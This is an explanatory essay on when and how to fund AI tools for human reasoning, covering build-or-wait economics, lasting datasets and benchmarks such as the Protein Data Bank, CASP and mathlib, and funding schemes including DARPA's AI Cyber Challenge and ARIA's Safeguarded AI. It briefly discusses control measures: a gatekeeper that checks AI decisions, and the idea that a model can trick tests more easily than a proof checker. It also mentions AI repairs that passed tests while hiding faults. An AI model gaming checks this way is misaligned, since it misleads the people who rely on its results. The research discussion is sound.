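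Forethought would still build some scaffolds that it expects the next generation of models to replace, because they could help during a critical period or speed up the collection of data that stays useful afterwards. This makes sense if the scaffold is cheap. An expensive one has to justify its cost in the months before a better model arrives, and Alexander put the specialised forecasters' lead over general models at only about six months.

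### When it pays to wait

Even if nobody else builds a tool, AI may soon make it much cheaper to build. Suppose it costs $1 million now and $250,000 in a year. Building it now costs an extra $750,000 and gives an extra year of use, so it pays only if a year of use is worth more than $750,000. More generally, building now is better than waiting if

value of use during the wait > cost now − cost later.

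The value of using a tool includes protection against unlikely events. If a tool lowered the chance of a $1 billion disaster that year by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $1 million on average, enough to justify building it now. Saving officials $600,000 of work a year would not be enough to justify building a tool yet.

But the best date may be somewhere in between. Suppose the cost of building the officials' tool falls steadily, halving every six months, and the tool is worth $50,000 a month. The funder wants to minimize the building cost plus the value lost by not having the tool sooner.

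| Build after | Building cost | Value lost by waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 3 months | $707,000 | $150,000 | $857,000 |
| 7 months | $445,000 | $350,000 | $795,000 |
| 12 months | $250,000 | $600,000 | $850,000 |
| 18 months | $125,000 | $900,000 | $1,025,000 |

Waiting another month is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a month of using the tool is worth. In this case, that is true for about the first seven months. By 18 months, the funder would have done better to build the tool at the start.

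The calculation changes if a company will build an equally good tool in a year and let everyone use it. A funder who waits then pays nothing, so a year of use has to be worth the full $1 million. If the company is only three months away, those three months have to be worth $1 million, so the tool must produce benefits at a rate of $4 million a year. Few tools would be that valuable, apart from those that might prevent a catastrophe.

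Forethought accepts part of the case for waiting. It expects some current work to become obsolete soon, and says that people who can realistically have a job done cheaply later could work on other things now. Formal verification of shared software was a good candidate for waiting, and Anthropic took it on once AI had made it cheaper.

For other work, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend choosing tasks that AI will be slow to automate, such as those that need human input or biological experiments. A funder gains little by waiting for these tasks to become cheaper, and because they take a long time, starting late delays the results.

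The best time to start can differ between parts of the same tool. Suppose $200,000 of the $1 million pays for recruiting and training users, which takes a year whenever it begins. The other $800,000 pays for software that will cost $200,000 a year from now.

- If the funder starts both now, the tool costs $1 million and is in use in a year, when the users are ready.
- If the funder prepares the users now and builds the software at the end of the year, the tool costs $400,000 and is in use at the same time.
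- If the funder puts off both for a year, the tool still costs $400,000 but comes into use a year later.

The example assumes that by then AI will write the software almost immediately, and that people will prepare for a tool they have never seen. Real users would probably want to try a version before preparing for it, so a funder might need to build a rough one early and replace it later.

### What holds tools up when software is cheap

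Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* extends this reasoning to a time when AI does much of the research and development. A few years ago, epistemic tools were poor mainly because the models were. Forethought thinks many useful tools could now work with existing models, and that the main obstacle is too little effort to develop them. Forethought expects computing power, trust and ways of checking the truth to become the main bottlenecks as AI takes over development.

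Once development is automated, computing power would matter because developers could use it to run AI researchers, test ideas and train specialised models. Those with the most money could then build the best tools. Forethought therefore wants to persuade AI companies, large charities and governments to care about these tools before that happens.

Cotra's analysis of research at Anthropic shows how computing power could limit progress. In a simple model that gives equal importance to labour and to computing power for experiments,

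research speed = √(labour × computing power).

If AI multiplies the labour by ten while the computing power stays the same, research goes only about 3.2 times as fast.

So far, computing power seems to be a fairly loose limit on progress. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that progress roughly doubled and a shortage of computing power did not stop it. This is evidence against the strictest versions of the bottleneck view, though Davidson still thinks a shortage could slow research later.

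Both write about research on leading AI models, but a public-interest tool may need far fewer experiments. A small charity could develop a fact-checker on a rented model without much computing power. Checking every post on a large social network would take much more, and the charity would have to pay for it for as long as the service ran.

Trust is hard to buy. People adopt tools they trust, and they come to trust tools that many others use, so Forethought expects early tools to shape what people rely on later. Its earlier essay *Project ideas* also argues for starting a trustworthy institution soon, because a reputation takes years to earn. The need for human approval can also delay a faster tool, as it already does on Community Notes, where AI-written notes have to wait for human raters.

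*Project ideas* gives another reason to seek trust early. On many controversial questions, nobody yet knows which side careful AI research would support, so people on both sides might agree now on what would make an AI system reliable. Once the answers are known, those who dislike them will have a reason to reject the method. This seems plausible for disputes that AI has not yet been widely used to judge, but it may be too late for fact-checking of party politics, where people already suspect the checkers of taking sides.

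An early start can also backfire if a mediocre tool wins people's trust and keeps it after better ones appear. Forethought acknowledges this risk but replies that some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway. That gives careful developers a reason to compete early, provided their first version deserves the trust it gets.

Forethought also expects automation to weaken an advantage that responsible organisations have in tracking misinformation. Today this work takes editorial judgement and subject knowledge, which these organisations tend to have more of than others. Once AI does most of the work, anyone with enough computing power can build a convincing rival.

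The lack of ways to check whether an AI's answers are true may be the hardest bottleneck to remove. Coding agents improved quickly partly because a computer can test whether a program works. Forecasts are also easy to score once the outcome is known. But when an AI clarifies a difficult concept, people may not be able to tell a correct explanation from one that merely feels satisfying. Training the AI on their reactions could then make it more persuasive without making it more accurate.

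METR's November results suggest that this problem is real. Its staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models were much better at coding, where a computer can check the answer.

Human judges can fill the gap, but they will make up a larger share of the cost as everything else gets cheaper. Suppose a developer spends $90,000 on software and $10,000 on expert judgements. If the cost of the software falls to $9,000, the judgements rise from 10% of the total cost to just over half. Using AI judges would save that money, but their mistakes could pass into the tools they help train.

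Forethought does not expect every tool to run into this problem soon. A developer can make a fairly useful tool by relying on the general good judgment of existing models. But it is hard to make the tool excellent if the developer can't tell whether a change has improved it.

If Forethought is right about the bottlenecks, waiting for cheaper software solves only part of the problem. A funder could put off most of the programming but start now on building trust and developing ways to judge quality. Forethought also argues for serious investment in the tools themselves before they become trivially cheap, because the order in which capabilities arrive may matter a lot. The arithmetic on changing that order supports this for tools that would otherwise arrive at about the same time as a danger, but much less for other tools.

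A good early tool might also keep having an effect after a better model replaces it, through the habits and institutions it helped to improve. This is more likely if better judgement makes further improvement easier. In its essay on AI for epistemics, Forethought suggests that good ways of forming beliefs can reinforce themselves, while people with poor ones find it harder to see what would improve them.

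### How many people should work on this?

Informed people who take the timing argument seriously still disagree about how much effort it justifies. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's figure of 30% of the existential-risk field applied to March 2025. They thought more than half could reasonably work on AI tools once the tools had become a big deal. In their view, a person who improves a tool can direct far more thinking than they could do alone. They also argued that many people can build tools in parallel, while people who try to influence politics often compete for a few powerful positions.

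The EA Forum commenter who put the figure closer to 5% thought some of the preparation would take little time. For example, research organisations already keep their old drafts and meeting notes, and could share them as training data once AI could learn from them. Contractors or AI could build the interfaces.

80,000 Hours suggested a few hundred people for this work, but it notes that there are few ready-made jobs, which means many of them would have to start their own projects. It also notes that some of the work will have very little effect. However, it says it may be underrating the area, because Forethought is more optimistic.

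These estimates are hard to compare because two are shares and one is a number of people. For example, 300 people would be 30% of a hypothetical field of 1,000, 15% of a field of 2,000, and 5% of a field of 6,000.

All three figures are rough judgements, and using a single figure for every tool hides important differences between them. Companies now compete to make forecasts more accurate, so adding people to that work probably brings progress forward by less than it would have in early 2025. Companies still have little reason to build tools for treaty verification, so a few dozen people starting on them now could plausibly bring progress forward by more than several hundred people joining forecasting startups would.

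## What preparatory work is still useful when better models arrive?

A funder who starts on an AI tool early needs to choose work that the next model will not replace. Some preparation stays useful for decades. Scientists began an archive of protein structures in 1971, and Google DeepMind trained its AlphaFold system on it half a century later. Some is useful for much less time. Software written around one model, for example, may be useful for only a few months.

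### How long each kind lasts

The lifetimes in this table are rough judgements.

| Preparation | What it gives a later tool | What makes it obsolete | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Examples to learn from | Models that no longer need them, or changes in the world | Years to decades |
| Benchmarks | A target, and a way to compare versions | Models that score close to the maximum | Months to a few years, unless someone adds harder tasks |
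| Scaffolds | Better results from today's model | The next model | Months |
| Interfaces and complementary technology | A safe and convenient way to use the tool | New ways of working with AI | A year or two for an interface, longer for a privacy system |
| Readiness of users | People and rules prepared for the tool | Staff turnover | Years |
| Reserved computing power | Capacity when everyone wants it | Growth in the total supply, or a broken promise | The length of the agreement |

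Expensive preparatory work can be better value than cheap work if it stays useful for longer. Suppose a $120,000 scaffold helps for six months and a $1.2 million dataset helps for ten years. The scaffold costs $20,000 per month of use, and the dataset costs $10,000. But if no model can learn from the dataset for the first five of those years, it costs $20,000 per month of use, the same as the scaffold.

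Forethought describes three ways to prepare data. The first is to collect it now, for example by asking people to judge which decisions were wise. The second is to set up a process that keeps collecting it, such as recording researchers' discussions. The third is to design a way for AI to produce its own data, as AlphaGo did. The first two happen at human speed, so more AI labour later may not speed them up much. The third is worth starting early because models may be able to learn from a good scheme before they can invent one.

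A scaffold's code goes out of date quickly, but some of the knowledge behind it may last. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden expects future forecasting systems to move freely between considerations instead of following fixed steps. They would probably still check how often similar events have happened, as good human forecasters do. Similarly, AI can rewrite an interface's code in a day, but someone still has to find out what confuses the users.

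Forethought recommends that organisations prepare for tools that do not exist yet by using standard templates, documenting their processes and saving examples of good work. It also suggests looking for tasks that come up often and have clear inputs and outputs. Where the main obstacle is adoption, it favours getting early versions into use even if they are not very good, because users become familiar with them and report problems.

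Agreements to reserve computing power have a poor record so far. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team responsible for this research had never received that computing power, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. The promise would have lost value even if OpenAI had kept it, because it covered a fixed amount. If the company's total computing power had grown fourfold, the promised amount would have fallen from 20% of the total to 5%. A promised share of future computing power would keep pace with growth, but someone would still need to be able to enforce the promise.

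### The Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape helps explain what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Researchers often have to grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the positions of the atoms from how the X-rays scatter.

*The data universe of structural biology* (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020) recounts the history of the Protein Data Bank. Scientists published the first protein structures in 1960, when sharing the data meant mailing punched cards or magnetic tapes. At a meeting in June 1971, the crystallographer Walter Hamilton offered to run a shared archive at the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory. The Protein Data Bank opened that year with seven structures.

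At first researchers chose whether to contribute, and the archive's staff wrote letters asking them to. In the 1980s some scientists began campaigning for journals to make sharing a condition of publication, and almost 200 signed a petition. The International Union of Crystallography published guidelines in 1989, and eventually nearly all the relevant journals required deposit.

Quality control took even longer to establish. Early staff checked files for obvious errors but could not compare them with the experimental measurements, which researchers did not have to submit until 2008. After that rule changed and some structures were suspected of being fraudulent, experts tested possible checks on all 70,000 structures then in the archive. Changing the file format was also slow. The old format, based on 80-column punched cards, could not hold large structures in a single file, but hundreds of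 programs relied on it. A replacement came out in 1997, software developers agreed to adopt it in 2011, and the archive made it compulsory for X-ray structures in 2019.

The US government has supported the Protein Data Bank continuously since 1971, according to *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models*, and the archive held more than 227,000 structures by 2024. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, a paper on the archive's European branch, cites an estimate that repeating the experiments would cost about $19 billion. That estimate covers the experiments, which scientists did mainly for their own research, and not the archive's preparatory work of collecting the results, checking them and putting them in one format.

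### The CASP contest

By the early 1990s several groups said they could predict protein structures by computer, but some had tested their methods on proteins whose structures they already knew. In 1994 the computational biologist John Moult and colleagues started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) to test these methods fairly. Every two years, the organisers publish the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. Entrants submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results.

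In *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, Chen explains that a score of 100 means the prediction matches the experiment exactly, while a score in the 20s or 30s means it looks nothing like the real structure. Moult told Chen that without clear tests, researchers would have spent years on enthusiasms that turned out to be "duds".

CASP offers no prize money and is cheap to run. The grant record *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* shows an award of $638,990 from the US National Institutes of Health for 2024. Even if the contest had cost that much every year from 1994 to 2020, the total would be about $17 million, less than a thousandth of the estimated cost of repeating the archive's experiments.

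CASP has remained useful after AlphaFold solved its earlier tasks because it keeps adding harder ones. For the 2026 contest, it asked laboratories for structures that AlphaFold 3 struggles with, including antibodies attached to their targets. Laboratories had supplied 1,300 structures over the first sixteen rounds. Xinhua (2026) reported in November that a Chinese team had come first in several categories, including complexes of immune-system proteins.

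### Would AlphaFold have come without them?

Hassabis (2024), then head of DeepMind, said in his Nobel lecture that AlphaFold's training started from about 170,000 structures in the archive. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system works. AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with related sequences, partly because amino acids that change together over evolution often sit close together in the folded protein. It then predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen and refines its prediction several times.

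DeepMind also used computing power to enlarge its training data. It used a trained version of AlphaFold to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new version on these together with the experimental structures. This made the system considerably more accurate.

At CASP in 2020, AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was 2.8 ångströms. According to Chen, earlier scores generally ranged from the 30s to the 50s, and AlphaFold's were in the 90s.

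AlphaFold could hardly have learned to predict protein structures in 2020 without a large set of known ones, and *PDBe and PDBe-KB* says it would have been impossible. A company might have collected the structures itself, but it would have had to persuade thousands of laboratories to hand over their work, and drug companies, which also determine structures, keep many of theirs secret.

CASP would have been easier to replace. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold on structures added to the archive after the model's training cutoff, and the typical error was 1.46 ångströms. DeepMind could therefore have measured its progress without a contest. But CASP helped the whole field drop poor methods, and it gave outsiders a reason to believe the result. It may also have influenced DeepMind's choice of problem. Moult told Scientific American in 2026 that the company had picked protein folding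 because it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded.

It is less clear how much DeepMind's own work mattered, because other groups might have used the same data a few years later. *OpenProteinSet* reports that OpenFold, a free copy of AlphaFold 2, scored 73.8 on proteins from the next contest, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold 2. OpenFold's developers followed DeepMind's published design and used AlphaFold's trained parameters for one step. Their result shows that others could repeat the work using public data, but not that they would have invented the method.

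Berman and colleagues note that the archive's founders already hoped structures would help with prediction. The founders could not have planned for deep learning, which did not yet exist in its modern form. A funder can therefore sometimes recognise useful data long before knowing how AI will use it.

Still, not every scientific database will lead to an AlphaFold. In *AlphaFold*, Birney, who directs a European institute that maintains such databases, credits AI talent, open data kept up over decades, and a well-run contest. Protein folding also had a checkable answer for each protein. For RNA, a related molecule, a good test has not made up for a shortage of data. Scientists know far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, and CASP's organisers found in 2024 that deep learning usually predicted RNA structures no better than older methods did.

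The old data remain useful to today's general models. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) asked 12 coding agents to predict protein structures without specialised neural networks. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.2, scored 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures and 24.1 without it. By CASP's standards, a score of 24.1 means the predictions looked nothing like the real proteins.

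### Lean and mathlib

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a machine to check. A user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the ones before. Leonardo de Moura began developing it at Microsoft Research in 2013, so a company paid for the early work.

A proof checker by itself contains very little mathematics. In 2017 volunteers, many of them academics, started mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proofs that lets users build on earlier results instead of starting from the axioms. By 2025 it contained more than 200,000 theorems. The volunteers review each other's contributions, which keeps definitions in different parts of mathematics compatible.

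Charitable money came later. In 2021 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre for formal mathematics. The Simons and Sloan foundations and the philanthropist Richard Merkin then backed a nonprofit founded in 2023 to develop Lean itself.

Mathlib has needed constant maintenance. Lean 4 was incompatible with Lean 3, so the volunteers had to convert about a million lines of code. Software produced a first draft, and the volunteers repaired it, finishing in July 2023. Without that work, mathlib would have been stuck on a version of Lean that Lean's developers no longer improved.

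Lean gives AI developers an automatic and almost infallible way to check answers, which most subjects lack. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof. DeepMind first trained the system on about 300,000 proof steps from mathlib, then had a model translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. AlphaProof attempted these, Lean checked its proofs, and the system learned from the attempts that worked. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

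In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for the proof checker Lean, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The same week, Lean checked OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the shortest routes along the edges of many-dimensional shapes, according to Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026).

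AI would probably have become good at mathematics without Lean. In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems in ordinary language, with no proof checker. Other proof checkers also existed. Georges Gonthier had used one called Coq to verify the four-colour theorem in 2005, and OpenAI trained an early theorem-proving model on another, Metamath.

The stronger case for Lean and mathlib is that they let people trust AI's proofs sooner. Human experts can take months to check a long proof, and AI now produces proofs faster than experts can read them. Mathlib's definitions help because mathematicians have already reviewed and used them, and Lean does not check that a formal theorem means what its author intended. Without mathlib, AI companies could have paid people to write a library or had their models write one, but nobody has estimated how long that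 would have taken.

### Translation systems that did not last

From 1978 to 1992 the European Commission funded Eurotra, a project to translate automatically between the European Community's official languages. Teams in the member states wrote detailed grammars and dictionaries for the system to use. Eurotra trained many language researchers but never delivered a working product.

By then researchers at IBM had started using statistics to translate instead. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French, to estimate which words and phrases correspond. Google and others built large services on this approach, adding many components for matching and ordering phrases. Deep learning then replaced most of those components. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster et al., 2016) reported that the new method made about 60% fewer errors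 than Google's existing one.

The translated texts outlasted both kinds of system. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, which Google researchers trained on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences, some from the European Parliament. They measured its quality with BLEU, a scoring method that IBM researchers had published in 2002.

A system that later becomes obsolete can still be worth funding if people use it in the meantime. The Commission bought Systran, an existing rule-based translator, in 1976 and used it for decades. Eurotra's grammars did not produce a service at the time, and they did not become an important part of later systems. A funder who builds something that better AI will replace should therefore make sure people can use it right away.

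### Choosing work that will last

Translation is a good example of the pattern that the computer scientist Rich Sutton described in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly try to build their own understanding of a subject into AI systems, which helps at first, but that general methods that use more computing power eventually do better. In chess, for example, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat programs built around human strategy. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing power.

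Finnveden argues that developers of epistemic tools should "leverage computation rather than human knowledge". A hand-written list of rules for spotting false claims may help today's model but limit a better one. A method for generating and scoring millions of forecasting questions becomes more useful as computing power gets cheaper, and developers can test a small version now.

Human data can still be useful. Sutton objected to building human ideas into the method, whereas protein structures and translated sentences are data the method can learn from. Built-in knowledge can also help for a time, though we can't tell from Sutton's lesson how long. AlphaFold's designers built in a good deal of knowledge about physics and biology, and their system beat every rival in 2020. AlphaFold 3 later used a simpler design with less built-in knowledge.

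Finnveden's other main rule is to avoid work that companies have strong reasons to do, such as teaching AI agents to carry out longer tasks or use websites. A small team would probably do this work worse than the companies and finish later. It should still keep in touch with the people doing it, to plan around their progress. Even if a project is short-lived, its staff may have learned skills that help them improve the next generation of tools.

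Both histories also support choosing work that takes calendar time or needs many participants. Journals took years to require protein structures, and mathlib's volunteers needed time to agree on definitions. AI can write software faster than people can, but it cannot consent on a laboratory's behalf or make up for ten years of missing records.

These rules can conflict. Asking experts to judge thousands of answers takes human time, which is a reason to start early, but a later model may not need the judgements. Collecting material that serves several purposes is safer. For example, a set of claims with evidence and agreed verdicts can train one model, test the next and help people decide whether to trust either.

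### Models that have not seen the future

Finnveden proposed training models only on old data. A developer has to plan for this before the training run begins, because developers normally mix old and new text during training, and there is no reliable way to remove the newer knowledge afterwards.

Finnveden suggests training a model on text in the order people wrote it. A developer could then save a copy at each date and get a series of models with different cutoff dates from a single run. But models might learn less well this way. Developers also sometimes train a model on the same text several times, and it is unclear whether they should finish repeating the old text before moving on to the new.

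Companies are unlikely to risk an expensive training run on an untested method, so small trials must first test whether training on data in date order does any harm. A government or charity could pay for these trials without training a leading model itself.

Someone also has to work out when each text was written. Possible clues include archived copies of the web, the dates that websites give, and an AI model's estimate from the content. Dating a new article too early is much worse than dating an old one too late, because it may show the model the answer to a test question, while the other mistake only leaves out a little information. Text written by AI poses a related problem, because a model trained on recent data may include some of that information in what it writes.

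Such models cannot replace experiments with people. People already know how past events turned out, so to test whether an AI adviser leads them towards the truth or misleads them, researchers have to ask about events that are still to come. If those events are a year away, the results will take a year, however good AI has become by then. Finnveden gives this as a reason to start these experiments soon.

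### Could the data wait?

The EA Forum commenter thought training data could wait, because research organisations already keep their old drafts and notes. This is largely right for written research, and it is a reason not to spend much on formatting files today. But scientists already had their protein coordinates on file, and it still took petitions, guidelines and new journal rules to get them to share the coordinates with the Protein Data Bank. The records that would help a negotiation tool, such as diplomats' private notes, are more sensitive than protein coordinates.

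Much useful information is also never written down. A research group may keep its final paper and several drafts but no record of the ideas it rejected in conversation, or why. Automated safety researchers could learn from those reasons, but nobody can reconstruct them reliably five years later, when some members have left and the rest know how things turned out.

An organisation can sensibly spend the money on what would be lost by waiting. It can leave its old reports where they are while asking staff and partners now for permission to use them later, and it can have researchers write a few lines about each idea when they drop it.

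## How can governments pay for tools that companies would not build?

A government that wants an AI tool nobody is building has four main ways to pay for it. It can offer a prize, give research grants, promise in advance to buy the finished tool, or order it under an ordinary contract. These differ mainly in when the government pays, which determines who loses money if the tool fails.

| Instrument | When the government pays | Who loses if the work fails | Gap it suits |
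|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | After a team meets a target or beats its rivals | The entrants | A goal that is easy to test and that many teams could reach in different ways |
| Research grant | Before or during the work | The government | Uncertain research whose results nobody can sell |
| Advance purchase commitment | When a product meets a set standard and users order it | The company | A product that experts can specify but whose buyers are too poor, few or unreliable to attract investment |
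| Ordinary procurement | In stages or on delivery | Either side, depending on the contract | A tool that public bodies would use themselves |

A grant lowers the builder's costs, while the other three add to its revenue. A payment that depends on success has to be larger than a grant to have the same effect. If five equally good teams compete for a $10 million prize, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so each should value the prize at $2 million. A team that would have to spend $3 million will stay out unless it expects something else from the contest, such as publicity or a product it can sell.

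### What the AI Cyber Challenge bought

From 2023 to 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help.

A prize alone would have shut out teams that could not fund their own work, so DARPA first gave seven small companies $1 million each to prepare. In the semifinal, it chose seven finalists from 42 teams and awarded them $2 million each (DARPA, 2024). Team Atlanta, a group from Samsung, Georgia Tech and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize in the August 2025 final. Second place received $3 million and third place $1.5 million. DARPA awarded $29.5 million altogether.

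Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the final from the contest's records. Some of these researchers work at institutions that competed, including Georgia Tech. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The systems ran for about 143 hours on real programs written in C and Java, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The organisers wrote most of these flaws by hand so that language models could not have seen them in training.

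A working repair earned 3 to 6 points, while an input that proved a flaw existed earned only 1 or 2, because a repair helps a program's maintainers more. Last-minute answers earned half as much as immediate ones. The organisers took 6% off a team's score on a program if half the team's answers were wrong, and 13% if 60% were wrong. In the semifinal, teams could repair only flaws they had found themselves, which hurt teams that were better at repairing. For the final, the organisers tested each repair against the attacks that all the teams had found.

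The finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 repairs, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 repairs. CyberScoop reported that all 11 repairs in DARPA's count were to Java programs.

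Each successful task, such as proving a flaw or repairing one, cost about $152. That average is based on the $359,000 that the teams spent on computing and language models during the final, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. It excludes the prize money and two years of engineering, so it measures the cost of running the finished systems but not what the government paid to get them.

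Much of the final was easier than the headline results suggest. Zhang and colleagues showed that fuzzing, an old method that feeds a program varied inputs until it crashes, could find 34 of the planted flaws. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, mainly because language models could read the code. But several systems broke down partway through, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic methods would have finished in the top three. The contest therefore rewarded reliability, which is useful to a government that wants a usable tool.

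Wrong repairs are a bigger worry. Zhang and colleagues ran two simple AI repair agents on the same flaws and manually checked the repairs that passed every automatic test. They found 38% of one agent's repairs and 46% of the other's were faulty. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and a few introduced new bugs. Most finalists did better, but two got fewer than a third of their repairs right.

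All seven finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the results. A company that had paid for the work might well have kept it private. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that used their systems in critical infrastructure. Volunteer maintainers have still had trouble adopting the systems, which the finalists designed for clusters of cloud machines and budgets of hundreds of dollars per program. Volunteers need something cheap that runs on one computer, and a follow-up project called OSS-CRS is working on this.

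Eight months after the contest's final, Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed how much better general-purpose models had become at hacking. The contest systems can switch to newer models, but some of their specialised parts may no longer add much.

### Two British grant programmes

Prizes work badly when nobody can say in advance what success would look like, as is the case for much research on AI alignment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) chose to fund this research with grants. Its Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), AISI announced the first awards on February 20, 2026, by which time the fund had grown to £27 million.

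UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60 projects with an average grant of about £450,000. One grant went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Another went to LawZero, a nonprofit building an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It is too early to tell whether these projects have made AI safer.

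The institute had said it would open applications for another round in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later announced that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A lack of money may not be the reason. In October the government allotted the institute £120 million for testing, research and standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Charities can outspend such a fund. The alignment nonprofit Resolution has a single $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, more than four times the Alignment Project's total, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

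Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has changed direction more sharply. The British government set up ARIA to fund high-risk research. The programme's original plan, published in early 2024, was to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that would check its decisions against a mathematical model and prove that they were safe enough. One part of the programme would build tools for writing the models and proofs. A nonprofit would then receive £18 million to train AI systems to use the tools, and another part of the programme would try the tools out on problems such as balancing an electricity grid.

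ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general models would probably soon do what the money was meant to achieve. He also thought ARIA would most likely reject every applicant anyway, and a colleague suggested stopping immediately.

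This was a sensible response to the risk that better general models would overtake the work, and few public funders could have responded so quickly. But ARIA had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It later also dropped a planned second round of applications to power grids and similar systems.

The £18 million went into the tools instead, and the programme turned to cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, its new director, Ammann, gives a second reason for the change: governments had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, including code on millions of Android devices. An earlier project interviewed more than 80 people who work in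 medicine supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The main toolkit is still under development, and the programme ends in late 2027.

Companies may overtake the new plan too. Anthropic and Theorem announced their proofs for 123 libraries five months after Ammann published the plan. ARIA's best protection against this is that its toolkit could be useful to those companies. Dalrymple expects AI developers to train models with it, because it is much harder for a model to trick a proof checker than a set of tests.

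### Promising to buy what does not exist yet

A company may refuse to develop a product even when its future customers have money, because it expects them to push the price too low for it to recover the development cost. Suppose a vaccine costs $500 million to develop and $2 a dose to make. Once the company has spent the $500 million, it is better off selling at $2.10 a dose than not selling at all, so a large buyer can push the price down almost that far.

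Around 2000, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a solution now called an advance market commitment. Before the research begins, donors sign a binding contract to add, say, $10 to the price of each of the first 100 million doses of a vaccine. They pay only if the vaccine meets a set standard and countries order it and pay a low price themselves. With $1 billion on offer, a company with a 50% chance of success could justify spending $500 million on research. In return, the company promises to sell later doses cheaply.

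In 2007, Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing several hundred thousand young children a year. The target was 200 million doses a year. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each agreed to provide 30 million a year for ten years. That was 15% of the target, so each qualified for 15% of the fund, or $225 million. They received $7 for early doses, half of it from the fund, and at most $3.50 for later ones. Each company's share of the fund was enough to cover the extra $3.50 on about 64 million of the 300 million doses it promised.

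Kremer, Levin and Snyder reviewed the scheme in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). By then more than 150 million children had received the vaccines, which had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Use of the vaccines in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than use of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This is the best evidence that the scheme helped, though the two vaccines differed in other ways.

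The pneumococcal scheme did not really test whether a commitment can lead companies to develop a new product, because Pfizer already sold an earlier version in rich countries and both companies' new vaccines were nearly finished. The money mainly led them to build more factories and sell to poor countries sooner. Critics complained that the scheme overpaid two large companies. A cheaper vaccine from the Serum Institute of India, at about $2 a dose, did not arrive until 2020.

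Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests that governments commit to paying a certain amount for access to AI with particular abilities, perhaps as measured by benchmarks. Its examples include AI for forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation and finding agreements that benefit both sides. The essay mentions the idea briefly, alongside grants, prizes and building the tools directly, and doesn't work out the prices or standards.

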